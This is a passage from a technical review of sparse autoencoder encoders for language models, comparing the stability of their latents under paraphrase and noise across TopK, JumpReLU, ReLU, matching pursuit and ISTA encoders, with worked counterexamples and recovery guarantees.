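Li's interventions changed the activation directly, whereas Huang and colleagues changed the text. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with three widths and three values of k, with three training runs per combination. GPT-4o paraphrased the test texts, and the researchers checked that the meaning was the same. They define a latent's sensitivity as the chance that it stays on under paraphrase. The table shows the sensitivity of rare latents, again those on for 0.5% to 5% of activations, averaged over the three widths. The last column gives the share of inputs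 on which tₖ and tₖ₊₁ differed by less than 0.01.

| k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a crowded cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Width had little effect on sensitivity, which averaged 0.575 across values of k with 3,072 latents, 0.589 with 6,144 and 0.570 with 12,288. Raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the reconstruction error of the widest SAEs from 1.35 to 0.89, so choosing k by reconstruction alone would select the SAE whose rare latents were least stable.

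Huang and colleagues attribute the result to crowding. A larger k puts the cutoff further down the ranking, where many latents have similar scores, so a small shift is enough to reorder them. Some of the decline may also come from differences in which latents fall in the 0.5% to 5% band. The average latent is on for at most k/width of activations, which ranges from 0.26% to 4.2% across these SAEs, so the band contains different kinds of latents in different SAEs.

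Rarity also matters less than the earlier comparison of common and rare latents suggests. In those SAEs, which had k = 128, only 24 latents belonged to the common, very stable group. The 511 latents in the middle band had a sensitivity of 0.617, only slightly higher than the 0.585 of the 2,599 rare latents.

If crowding is the cause, latents with small margins should be the ones that drop out. Huang and colleagues tested this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a latent that dropped out had a smaller margin than one that stayed on. A value of 0.5 would mean that margins don't help predict which latents drop out. The AUROC was 0.728 at layer 8, based on one training run, and between 0.747 and 0.850 at six other layers.

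They also sorted cases into eight equal groups by margin. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% of cases dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group. These percentages probably overstate how well margins predict real flips. The groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of 295 text pairs, so they seem to include every latent in the top 128, even those with negative scores that were never on. The groups alone would imply an AUROC of about 0.90, but the lower figure of 0.728 is probably a better guide to latents that were on.

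The same pattern appeared in a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B.

| Margin on the original text | Average margin, original | Average margin, paraphrase | Latents that turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.196 | 0.10 | −0.34 | 61.8% |
| 0.196 to 0.546 | 0.37 | −0.02 | 48.5% |
| 0.546 to 1.411 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 28.6% |
| 1.411 to 3.131 | 2.13 | 1.68 | 11.3% |
| 3.131 to 7.584 | 4.70 | 3.95 | 3.8% |
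| Above 7.584 | 16.46 | 15.50 | 1.5% |

JumpReLU latents don't compete for places, so competition isn't needed to produce the pattern. The pattern follows partly from the definition of the margin, because a latent turns off exactly when its score falls by more than its margin. Small margins must therefore go with more flips unless paraphrases move high scores much further than low ones. We also can't tell from the margin what moved the score, since a change in the feature, interference from other features and a change in the encoder's error would all produce a table like this one.

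The scores also moved further than "crowding" suggests. In the first row, the average score fell by 0.43, more than four times the average margin. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, because many of the latents that were barely on for the original happened to have unusually high scores there. Results for the TopK SAEs look similar. Huang and colleagues examined 49 cases in which a rare latent left the top 128, and its median rank on the paraphrase was 158, so most of these latents missed the cutoff by more than a few places.

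### A repair that leaves the model unchanged

Huang and colleagues then tried to make the latents more stable by changing how they trained the SAE. Let h be the activation for a text and h′ the activation for its paraphrase. For each latent i that is on for h, they added a training penalty proportional to

max(0, 0.01 − (s_i(h′) − B(h′))),

where B(h′) is a smooth average of the eight scores just below the cutoff on the paraphrase. The penalty disappears once latent i scores slightly higher than these near misses. They call the method pairwise rank stabilization.

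On 1,712 text pairs not used to design the repair, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555. Reconstruction error barely changed, going from 0.880 to 0.888.

The ordinary and repaired SAEs received the same activations from the same language model for every text and paraphrase, so the difference between their results must come from the SAEs. The repair removed about a sixth of the original dropouts, which means the activations after a paraphrase still contained enough information for an encoder to keep more latents on. We can't tell from this comparison whether the remaining dropouts came from the SAE or the model.

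It also doesn't prove that the dropouts it removed were mistakes, since some latents may track wording that a paraphrase replaces. Training can keep such a latent on by making it less specific. In the extreme, an SAE that turned on the same k latents for every text would have perfect sensitivity but be useless.

Huang and colleagues checked for this by comparing true paraphrases with paraphrases of unrelated texts. After the repair, the share of rare latents that stayed on for the true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755. But the share that was on for an unrelated paraphrase rose almost as much, from 0.452 to 0.507. The gap grew only from 0.238 to 0.248, so much of the improvement may come from latents that turn on more readily for any text.

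Rare latents were on for nearly half of the unrelated paraphrases, which is odd. A likely reason is that Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of a text before encoding them. Such an average never occurs at any position in the model, and SAEs are ordinarily trained on activations from single tokens. The sensitivities may therefore be quite different from those found by following a latent at one word.

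The repair also does not show that crowding caused the dropouts, because it did not reduce crowding. The share of inputs with a crowded cutoff was 54.0% before and 54.4% after. Another method that Huang and colleagues tried widened the gap at the cutoff and halved this share to 26.8%, but sensitivity fell from 0.585 to 0.428 on the pairs used for development. That method is a poor test of crowding because it also quadrupled the reconstruction error and left about a quarter of the latents permanently off. Still, its result does not support the idea that a wider gap is enough to raise sensitivity.

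The results for other models complicate the picture further.

| Model | Inputs with a crowded cutoff | Sensitivity of rare latents | Change after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 54.0% | 0.585 | +12.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 74.4% | 0.929 | +1.7 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.6% | 0.647 | −0.8 points |

The gain in the GPT-2 row is larger than 8.8 points because that row comes from the development pairs. The SAEs for Qwen had the most crowded cutoff and by far the most stable latents. Scores have a different scale in each model, so a gap of 0.01 isn't comparable between models, and Huang and colleagues compare the shares only within a model. That precaution is fair, but it means nobody can yet use this measure to predict which model's latents will be stable.

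### Comparing the rules on equal terms

No published study appears to have trained ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on the same activations, with the same width and sparsity, and counted flips under the same edits. The single-token attacks described earlier flipped latents in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, but in different language models.

Comparisons between encoder types need matched SAEs, as *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found for a different measure, the damage done by removing a latent. With SAEs of equal width on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, removing JumpReLU latents did more damage than removing TopK latents, whereas a comparison across different models had found the opposite. Two JumpReLU SAEs with different training recipes also differed strongly from each other, so a comparison between public releases may mostly reflect how their developers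 trained them.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested seven types of SAE, including ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU. They had a language model write new passages similar to ones that turned a latent on, rather than editing the originals, and measured the latent's sensitivity as how often it turned on for the new passages. Among SAEs with 65,000 latents, ReLU SAEs had the lowest sensitivity on Gemma 2 2B and were among the lowest on Pythia-160M. The differences between the other types were too noisy to rank them.

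Poor writing by the language model does not seem to explain the failures. Human judges looked at 62 new passages on which a latent had failed to turn on and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the latent's usual passages, compared with 83% of passages on which the latent was on.

ReLU scores low even though its values change smoothly. Smoothness limits how much the code changes when a latent flips, but it doesn't affect how often latents flip. A ReLU latent with a value of 0.001 is on, and a tiny disturbance can turn it off. This matches Li's ReLU pair, where crossings were frequent but contributed little to the change in the code.

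Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite of Huang and colleagues on size. In JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with one million. At a given width, sensitivity rose slightly when more latents were active. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that occurred fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, but this can't explain the disagreement, because that limit is far below the 0.5% at which Huang and colleagues' rare band begins. They also excluded latents that often failed to turn on when the surrounding text was cut short. Together, the two filters removed 79% of latents in the largest SAEs. The two studies also differ in their activation rule, the kind of new text they use and how they average over tokens, so it remains unclear whether a larger k makes latents less stable in general or only in SAEs like those of Huang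 and colleagues.

Baker and Li (2025) came closest to a controlled disturbance in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, where they added random noise to the encoder scores before applying the activation rule. They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on a one-layer language model, aiming for 256 active latents under each rule. They encoded the same activation twice with different noise and compared the two sets of active latents. The table gives the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either set. Two random sets of 256 would score 0.067.

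| Standard deviation of the initial noise | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 0.082 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| 0.135 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

At the lowest noise level, about 45% of the latents that TopK selected on one pass were selected again on the other, compared with about 83% for JumpReLU. The small gap between scores at the TopK cutoff helps explain this. In an SAE trained without noise, the median difference between the 256th and 257th scores was 0.0001, hundreds of times smaller than the weakest noise.

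The noise was also present in training, so this is weaker evidence for fixed thresholds than it seems. The overlap for JumpReLU stayed the same when the noise nearly tripled, which suggests that its encoder had learned scores and thresholds that could withstand the noise. The experiment therefore compares how well SAEs adapt to noise under each rule, as well as how the rules respond to it. Baker and Li also gave each latent its own independent noise, whereas a real change in the activation moves similar latents together, which makes it harder for one to overtake another. The comparison did not include a plain ReLU SAE, and one latent in eight was active, far more than in most SAEs for language models.

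Competition can be tested more cleanly by changing the rule after training while keeping the scores the same. Yin and colleagues describe public TopK SAEs that come with a stored threshold, equal to the average kth largest score. With this threshold, the same SAE can run like a JumpReLU SAE with about the same number of active latents. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar switch, which lowered the share of variance explained by a TopK SAE only from 0.8577 to 0.8511. Counting flips under both rules for the same edits would show how many happen only because one latent displaced another.

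## Matching pursuit and other iterative encoders

A one-pass encoder scores each latent against the whole activation, so every score includes any interference from the other active features. An iterative encoder first estimates the code, subtracts the reconstruction based on that estimate from the activation, and scores the latents again on the remainder, called the residual.

### Matching pursuit

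Matching pursuit adds one latent at a time. It starts with an empty code and a residual r equal to the activation (minus the offset b), then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the score d_i·r of every direction in the dictionary.
2. Choose the latent j with the highest score.
3. Add this score to latent j's value in the code.
4. Subtract (d_j·r)d_j from the residual.

Classical matching pursuit selects the latent whose score is largest in absolute value and allows negative entries in the code. SAE codes are usually non-negative, so the examples below select the latent with the largest positive score and stop when no score is positive.

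The fourth step removes leakage. If matching pursuit first chooses latent j with value v, the score of any other latent i becomes

d_i·r = d_i·h − v(d_i·d_j).

The second term is the interference that feature j, at strength v, causes in latent i. A fixed encoder row can't remove this interference separately for each input, because it has to apply the same correction to every input.

Two earlier examples show how subtracting one latent's contribution changes another latent's score. In the first, the directions are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.28, 0.96), and leakage from feature 2 raises the score of latent 1 to 0.70 in the one-pass encoder. Matching pursuit chooses latent 2 first, and after it subtracts that latent's contribution, the score of latent 1 drops to 0.064. In the second, the three directions are 120 degrees apart, and feature 1 lowers the score of latent 2 to −0.3, so the one-pass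 encoder misses feature 2. After matching pursuit subtracts the contribution of latent 1, the score of latent 2 rises to 0.15.

| True strengths | One pass with ReLU | Matching pursuit, two steps | Orthogonal matching pursuit, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1, 0), first example | (0.70, 1.06, 0.57) | (0.064, 1.06, 0) | (0.1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 0.2, 0), second example | (0.9, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.15, 0) | (1, 0.2, 0) |

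Matching pursuit finds the right latents here, but their values are slightly off because the first latent's value includes part of the other feature's contribution. Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects this by using least squares to refit the values of all the chosen latents after each choice, which leaves the residual perpendicular to all of their directions.

In plain matching pursuit, the residual is perpendicular only to the most recently selected direction, so the algorithm may have to select an earlier latent again. In the second example, if features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, the algorithm alternates between their latents, adding 0.5 to latent 1, 0.75 to latent 2, another 0.375 to latent 1, and so on. Both latents approach the correct value of 1 but never reach it.

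Both methods are greedy, so a bad first choice can cause large errors in the code. For example, suppose three latents have directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), and the input contains features 1 and 2 at strength 1. The third direction lies between the other two, so latent 3 scores 1.33, while the correct latents score 1 each. Matching pursuit chooses latent 3 first. The correct latents then score only 0.11 each, and the final code is (0.11, 0.11, 1.33). Orthogonal matching pursuit makes the same first mistake but recovers the true code if it is allowed a third step.

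### ISTA and FISTA

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) updates all the latents together. It solves the L1 version of the problem by alternating between two operations:

- a gradient step, which replaces z with z + ηDᵀ(h − Dz);
- soft thresholding, which subtracts ηλ from every entry and sets negative results to zero.

The step size η must be small enough for the updates to converge, and 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD is a safe choice.

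When the code starts at zero, the first round of ISTA gives ReLU(ηDᵀh − ηλ), which is the output of a ReLU encoder whose rows are scaled copies of the dictionary directions. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* makes this comparison and also compares a TopK encoder to one round of iterative hard thresholding, which keeps the k largest entries instead of shrinking them all.

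Later rounds of ISTA remove the leakage. In the first example, with λ = 0.2 and η = 0.5, all three latents are on after one round, at (0.25, 0.43, 0.19). As latent 2 grows, it explains more of the activation and the other two shrink. Latent 3 reaches zero in round 10 and latent 1 in round 18, while latent 2 settles at 0.86. Because the problem is convex, ISTA can undo early mistakes that matching pursuit often can't, but it needs many rounds and leaves the values of the remaining active latents too low.

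FISTA, the fast version, adds momentum. Before each gradient step, it moves the code a little further in the direction of its last change:

q = z⁽ᵗ⁾ + β(z⁽ᵗ⁾ − z⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾),

where β starts at zero and rises towards 1. The guaranteed error in the objective after t rounds then shrinks in proportion to 1/t² instead of 1/t. A learned variant, LISTA, turns the rounds into layers of a network and trains their weights. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite earlier work in which LISTA needed 10 to 20 layers to match the quality that FISTA reached in more than 100 rounds.

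Statisticians call the underlying effect explaining away. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, illustrate it with wet grass, which could mean rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the grass is just as wet. They also prove that a single weighted sum of the activation can't fully capture this effect. Suppose features are either on or off and the activation contains random noise. If a feature's direction partly overlaps with another's, no function of one such sum can always give the probability that the feature is present. Unlike the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues on one-pass encoders, this holds even if the model has as many dimensions as features.

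### Matching pursuit as an SAE encoder

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced the matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), which uses the greedy loop as its encoder. It has no encoder matrix because it uses the dictionary to compute both the scores and the reconstruction. During training, gradients pass back through every step of the loop, so the dictionary adapts to it.

Each step reduces the squared length of the residual by the square of the value it adds. More steps therefore never make the reconstruction worse, and a user can change the number of steps after training. The researchers tested this on a small four-layer language model trained on children's stories, with SAEs that used about 100 latents per activation. As they allowed more latents, the MP-SAE's error kept falling past 100, the ReLU SAE's levelled off and the TopK SAE's rose sharply. The error of an MP-SAE from early in training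 also levelled off, so the useful range of steps depends on the learned dictionary as well as the algorithm.

Their test with known features used 20 concepts arranged in a tree. Eleven were parents, and three of those had three children each. A child could be active only when its parent was. On average, 1.36 concepts were active at a time. When concepts on the same level were uncorrelated or had a correlation of 0.3, the MP-SAE recovered every concept's direction and strength. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed feature absorption: the parent's latent was too weak whenever a child was active. At a correlation of 0.6 the MP-SAE recovered the structure only partly, and at 0.9 every SAE did badly.

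This is good evidence that matching pursuit can avoid absorption, but the 20 concepts had 20 dimensions, so the test didn't involve superposition.

The other tests had no known features and mostly measured reconstruction. On four image models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT), with 25 times as many latents as dimensions, the MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs at the same sparsity. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same group, compared the MP-SAE with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 latents, the MP-SAE reconstructed the images best at every sparsity level, with half as many parameters as the others. With 10 active latents, its reconstruction kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. The first latents it selected tended to look like whole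 digits and the later ones like pen strokes.

Costa and colleagues also measured how much each direction overlapped with groups of others. The MP-SAE's dictionary had more overlap than those of the one-pass SAEs, but the latents the MP-SAE selected for any one input overlapped less. The MP-SAE can use similar directions because selecting one lowers the scores of the rest. In a one-pass encoder with the same dictionary, all of that overlap would cause leakage.

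*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* compared encoders on layer 18 of a larger language model, Qwen3-4B, and layer 5 of CLIP. Each SAE had four times as many latents as dimensions and could use 32 at a time. The iterative hard thresholding encoder refined a learned TopK code. The increase in loss is how much worse the model's predictions became when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation.

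| Encoder | Variance explained, CLIP | Increase in loss, CLIP | Variance explained, Qwen3-4B | Increase in loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| Hard thresholding, 4 rounds | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| Hard thresholding, 16 rounds | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, both iterative methods clearly beat TopK. On Qwen3-4B, matching pursuit cut the increase in loss by more than half, but 16 rounds of hard thresholding made it larger. The paper attributes this to a few latents in the language model that are far stronger than the rest. Matching pursuit subtracts these first, before they can distort the scores of weaker latents, whereas hard thresholding adjusts all latents at once. These strong latents probably also explain why every encoder captured 99.9% of the variance,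 which makes variance a poor guide to quality in this model.

### Cost per activation

Each step of matching pursuit compares the residual with the whole dictionary, which takes about as much compute as running a one-pass encoder. The same paper includes decoding in its count and finds that 32 steps take as much compute as 16 TopK passes. The steps must also run one after another, and finding k latents takes at least k steps.

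O'Neill and colleagues give formulas for the number of operations other encoders need. For 16,896 latents on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, an ordinary SAE needs about 52 million operations per activation. A multilayer encoder with 8,448 hidden units needs about 324 million, and an optimizer that runs for 100 iterations needs about 5.2 billion.

When the dictionary is fixed, a standard shortcut reduces the computation matching pursuit needs. Subtracting vd_j from the residual lowers the score of each latent i by v(d_i·d_j), so a program that has stored all the overlaps d_i·d_j can update the scores without using the residual. This requires storing 268 million numbers for 16,384 latents, which is manageable, but about 17 billion for 131,000. The shortcut is much less useful during training, because the overlaps change at every step.

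A dictionary that is quick to build can offset the compute that matching pursuit needs for encoding. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* builds its dictionary from sampled activations, adding an activation when matching pursuit reconstructs it poorly from the existing entries. This takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE, and the researchers used it on Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters.

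### Better reconstructions with worse latents

An encoder can reconstruct activations well using latents that don't correspond to the model's features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found this problem in MP-SAEs. They generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tended to occur together, and many belonged to hierarchies. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents because, they reasoned, real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has features.

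The MP-SAEs explained the most variance but did poorly on two measures of latent quality, the match between decoder directions and the true ones, and the F1 score. A latent has a high F1 score only if its feature is usually present when the latent is on, and the latent is on for most occurrences of the feature. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but had the best F1 score, about 0.88. F1 depends on which latents are on, so it is more informative about the support than reconstruction error is, although this experiment did not count flips.

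Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features the same. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more and the other SAEs explained less variance. The MP-SAEs explained more variance, but their latents got worse on both measures. This is probably because, with so much overlap, some direction nearly always fits part of the residual, even if its feature is absent. Choosing that direction improves the reconstruction but adds a false latent to the code.

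This differs from the perfect recovery in the tree experiment, where the tree had a dimension for every concept and the MP-SAE could learn a latent for each. In the larger test, at least three quarters of the features had no latent of their own, so the pursuit had to account for them with latents that represented something else. This test doesn't show whether a wide enough dictionary would solve the problem.

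The result also appears in a language model. Chanin had trained MP-SAEs with 32,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B for a 2025 post, *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, these reconstructed activations well but scored poorly on a standard set of interpretability tests.

Not all iterative encoders fail this way. Vafaii, Chanin and colleagues tested an iterative method called BeFOND on the same artificial data. It treats each latent as either on or off and adjusts the probabilities of all the latents being on together, with a prior that keeps most latents off. It recovered the dictionary better than one-pass SAEs, and its advantage grew as the features became more crowded, the opposite of what happened with MP-SAEs. So the problem probably comes from how matching pursuit chooses latents or trains its dictionary, not from iteration itself.

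### Whether a stronger encoder finds the model's own features

False latents, which indicate features that aren't in the activation, are a problem on any view. Bricken and colleagues worried about a different case, where a latent correctly indicates a feature in the activation that the model itself can't access.

O'Neill and colleagues argue that a one-pass encoder is too restrictive a standard, because an activation deep in a language model results from many rounds of computation. Later layers could also work together to read a feature that no single layer can read alone. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* cites a proof that transformers can run iterative algorithms like LISTA across their layers, but the proof doesn't show that trained language models do this. Even if they do, a feature that takes ten layers to extract isn't available to the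 next layer.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three encoders on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using 406 million tokens and a dictionary of 16,896 directions for each. The encoders were an ordinary ReLU SAE, a multilayer encoder, and the locally competitive algorithm, a form of iterative sparse coding, which they ran for 100 steps per batch.

They sampled 500 latents from each. GPT-4o received the ten tokens that activated a latent most strongly and the output tokens the latent most promoted or suppressed, then wrote a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which of at least ten new examples would activate the latent. The explanation score is the F1 score of those predictions.

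| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Average active latents | Latents that never turned on | Median explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Multilayer encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The count for iterative sparse coding leaves out values below 0.00001, since hardly any were exactly zero.

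O'Neill and colleagues conclude that encoders don't have to be simple to be interpretable. The multilayer result supports that, but an explanation score measures how well a short description predicts when a latent turns on, not whether the model uses the feature. One of the multilayer latents responds to the word "than" in comparisons and got a perfect score. Because the word appears in the text, a strong encoder could detect it in the activation whether or not any later layer uses that information. Conversely, a model may rely on a feature that is hard to put into words.

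The experiment also provides little evidence about iterative encoders in particular. The locally competitive algorithm did no better than the SAE, and its reconstruction was worse even after 100 steps. O'Neill and colleagues attribute its low score to poor training, so it was not a fair test of what good sparse inference would find. The multilayer encoder did much better, but it runs in one pass and doesn't subtract anything from the activation.

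With equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples, a judge who marked every example as activating would get an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the median for two of the three methods. O'Neill and colleagues also report a Kruskal-Wallis statistic of 1,856, but with 1,500 scores this statistic can't exceed 1,499. They may have tested more than one score per latent, or the number may be wrong. A gap between medians of 0.6 and 0.83 is still large for samples of 500.

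Interventions on the model are better evidence. The smaller increase in loss with matching pursuit on Qwen3-4B shows that the reconstruction as a whole kept more of the information later layers use, but not that those layers use the individual latents.

Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND, which uses an iterative encoder, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They used RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of something, such as the country a city is in, without disturbing its other attributes. BeFOND outperformed all the one-pass SAEs they tested, and was also better at detecting concepts with single latents. Its results kept improving as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the others mostly levelled off. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that iterative encoders mainly find features the model can't use. But BeFOND also learns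 its dictionary by a different rule, designed to help with rare features, so the encoder may explain only part of the improvement.

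## Whether more accurate inference is more stable

An encoder that always returned the true strengths would flip a latent only when its feature appeared or disappeared. But a more accurate encoder, such as matching pursuit, does not necessarily flip latents less often than a one-pass encoder. The three directions from the earlier examples are enough to show why.

### A counterexample in two dimensions

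The directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.28, 0.96). Compare two activations that differ by only 0.014. Both are almost equal mixtures of features 1 and 2:

h = (0.80, 0.41) = 0.4925d₁ + 0.5125d₂

h′ = (0.81, 0.40) = 0.51d₁ + 0.50d₂

Latents 1, 2 and 3 score 0.800, 0.808 and 0.170 on h, so matching pursuit chooses latent 2 first. Subtracting 0.808d₂ leaves the residual (0.315, −0.236). Latent 1 scores 0.315 on this residual and latent 3 scores −0.315, so matching pursuit chooses latent 1 second.

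On h′, the scores are 0.810, 0.806 and 0.157, so latent 1 is selected first. Subtracting 0.81d₁ leaves (0, 0.40). Latent 2 scores 0.320 on this residual, but latent 3 scores 0.384 and is selected instead. Latent 2 has turned off and latent 3 has turned on, although neither feature 1 nor feature 2 changed by more than 0.02.

The table compares four encoders. TopK uses the three directions as its encoder rows, with no offsets. The minimum-L1 code is the one that reconstructs the input exactly with the smallest sum of absolute activations.

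| Encoder | Code for h | Code for h′ | Length of the change in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit, two steps | (0.315, 0.808, 0) | (0.810, 0, 0.384) | 1.02 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, two steps | (0.493, 0.513, 0) | (0.927, 0, 0.417) | 0.79 |
| TopK, k = 2 | (0.800, 0.808, 0) | (0.810, 0.806, 0) | 0.010 |
| Minimum L1 | (0.493, 0.513, 0) | (0.510, 0.500, 0) | 0.022 |

Matching pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit both flip latents, but they reconstruct the activations more accurately than TopK does. TopK keeps the right latents on for both inputs, but it gives them values near 0.8 when the true strengths are near 0.5, and its reconstruction error is 0.54 on each activation. Matching pursuit has errors of 0.24 and 0.11, and orthogonal matching pursuit reconstructs both activations exactly.

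In this example, matching pursuit chooses the latent with the highest signed score at each step, as the MP-SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* does. Under the classical rule, which chooses the largest absolute score, latents 1 and 3 would tie at the second step on h. Extra steps don't repair the code for h′, because matching pursuit keeps alternating between latents 1 and 3 and never chooses latent 2.

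When feature 1 is even slightly stronger than feature 2, matching pursuit removes latent 1 first, leaving only the part of feature 2 perpendicular to d₁. This part points along (0, 1), which overlaps more with d₃ (0.96) than with d₂ (0.80), so matching pursuit selects latent 3 next instead of latent 2. The activation h lies only 0.009 from the line where the two features are equally strong. TopK and the minimum-L1 code would both keep their support for any change shorter than 0.39.

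Which encoder is more stable depends on the input. In the first example with these directions, matching pursuit avoided a false flip that a one-pass encoder made.

### When greedy selection finds the right latents

For some dictionaries, accuracy does bring stability. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest overlap, in absolute value, between any two of its directions. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, gave a condition under which orthogonal matching pursuit and L1 minimization both recover the right code. In terms of coherence, it guarantees success for every combination of k active features if

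k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Herzet, Soussen and colleagues (2012), in *Coherence-based Partial Exact Recovery Condition for OMP/OLS*, write the same condition as μ < 1/(2k − 1).

The reasoning is the same as for the earlier TopK condition, (2k − 1)μ < a/b, where a and b were the smallest and largest active strengths. Here only the strongest feature left in the residual has to score above every inactive feature at each step, so b replaces a and the right side becomes 1. After the least-squares refit, the residual is again a combination of the same k directions, so the argument applies to the next step too.

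In the counterexample, μ is 0.6, so the condition becomes k < 1.33. This allows only one active feature, and the example has two. The minimum-L1 code can still be right because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Unlike TopK's guarantee, this one doesn't weaken when the features' strengths are unequal. At a coherence of 0.015, it covers 33 features. Unequal strengths can even help. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS* (2014) proves that a weaker condition is enough when the strengths decay, with or without bounded noise.

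Within this range, two activations that contain the same features get the same support if the dictionary is correct and explains the whole activation. Real SAEs probably fall outside this range. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) reports a coherence of about 0.99 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and 1.000 for those on Llama 3.1 8B. At those values, the guarantee covers only activations with a single active feature.

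Coherence is a pessimistic measure because a single pair of near-duplicates can make it high, even if they are never on together. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports that learned dictionaries satisfy an approximate version of the restricted isometry property, which makes their codes nearly unique. This is compatible with high coherence if near-duplicates rarely appear in the same code. But the paper also changed the architecture and training of its SAEs, and it aimed to improve agreement between training runs, which doesn't measure flips.

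### How far an exact code can move

Even when the support stays the same, an exact code can be more sensitive than a one-pass code. Let D_S contain only the active directions. If they reconstruct the activation exactly before and after the edit, then

‖Δz‖ ≤ ‖Δh‖ / σ_min(D_S),

where σ_min, the smallest singular value, is the shortest length that D_S gives to any code of length 1. For two directions with a positive overlap c, it equals √(1 − c). For latents 1 and 2 this is 0.632, so the code can move up to 1.58 times as far as the activation. Between h and h′, the minimum-L1 code moved 1.52 times as far and the TopK code 0.72 times.

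The exact code moves further because it splits the activation between two similar directions, and a small change in the activation can shift a lot from one to the other. At an overlap of 0.99, the exact code can move 10 times as far as the activation. The code from a one-pass encoder whose rows are the same two directions can move at most 1.41 times as far as the activation.

The more a latent's value moves, the more easily it can reach zero. In an L1 code with penalty λ, the set of active latents changes when an active latent's value reaches zero, or when the dot product of an inactive latent's decoder direction with the reconstruction error rises to λ. If the solution is unique, the values change continuously with the input, so a latent turns on or off at a value near zero.

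Greedy methods can change their code abruptly after a small change in the input. Each step of matching pursuit is a TopK selection with k = 1, so a 32-step code involves 32 selections, any of which may be close to a tie. Many ties are harmless because two correct latents can be selected in either order and both still end up on. But when directions overlap strongly, an early swap changes every later residual, as in the counterexample.

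In the video experiment by Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, the exact solver's units switched state more often than the one-pass predictor's. This is consistent with the explanation above, though only for small image patches.

### A certified radius for the L1 code

The encoder gap makes it possible to calculate a distance within which an L1 code is safe. Sulam and colleagues compute

λ − |d_i·(h − Dz)|

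for every latent i. This is zero for active latents and shows how far each inactive latent is from turning on. They then choose a number s, at least as large as the number of active latents, and sort the results from smallest to largest. The encoder gap τ_s is the entry at position s + 1.

They prove that if the activation moves by a distance ν smaller than τ_s/2, every latent from that position onwards stays off. The activation h moves by ν and the reconstruction Dz moves by at most ν, so no latent's dot product with the leftover h − Dz can change by more than 2ν, which is too little to reach λ.

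This result protects only inactive latents. A second one limits the movement of the code, within the same radius, to ν/√(1 − η_s), where η_s measures how far the dictionary is from preserving the length of codes with s active latents. An active latent stays on if its value is larger than that. If s equals the number of active latents, the whole support is therefore safe as long as ν is smaller than both

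τ_s/2 and z_min √(1 − η_s),

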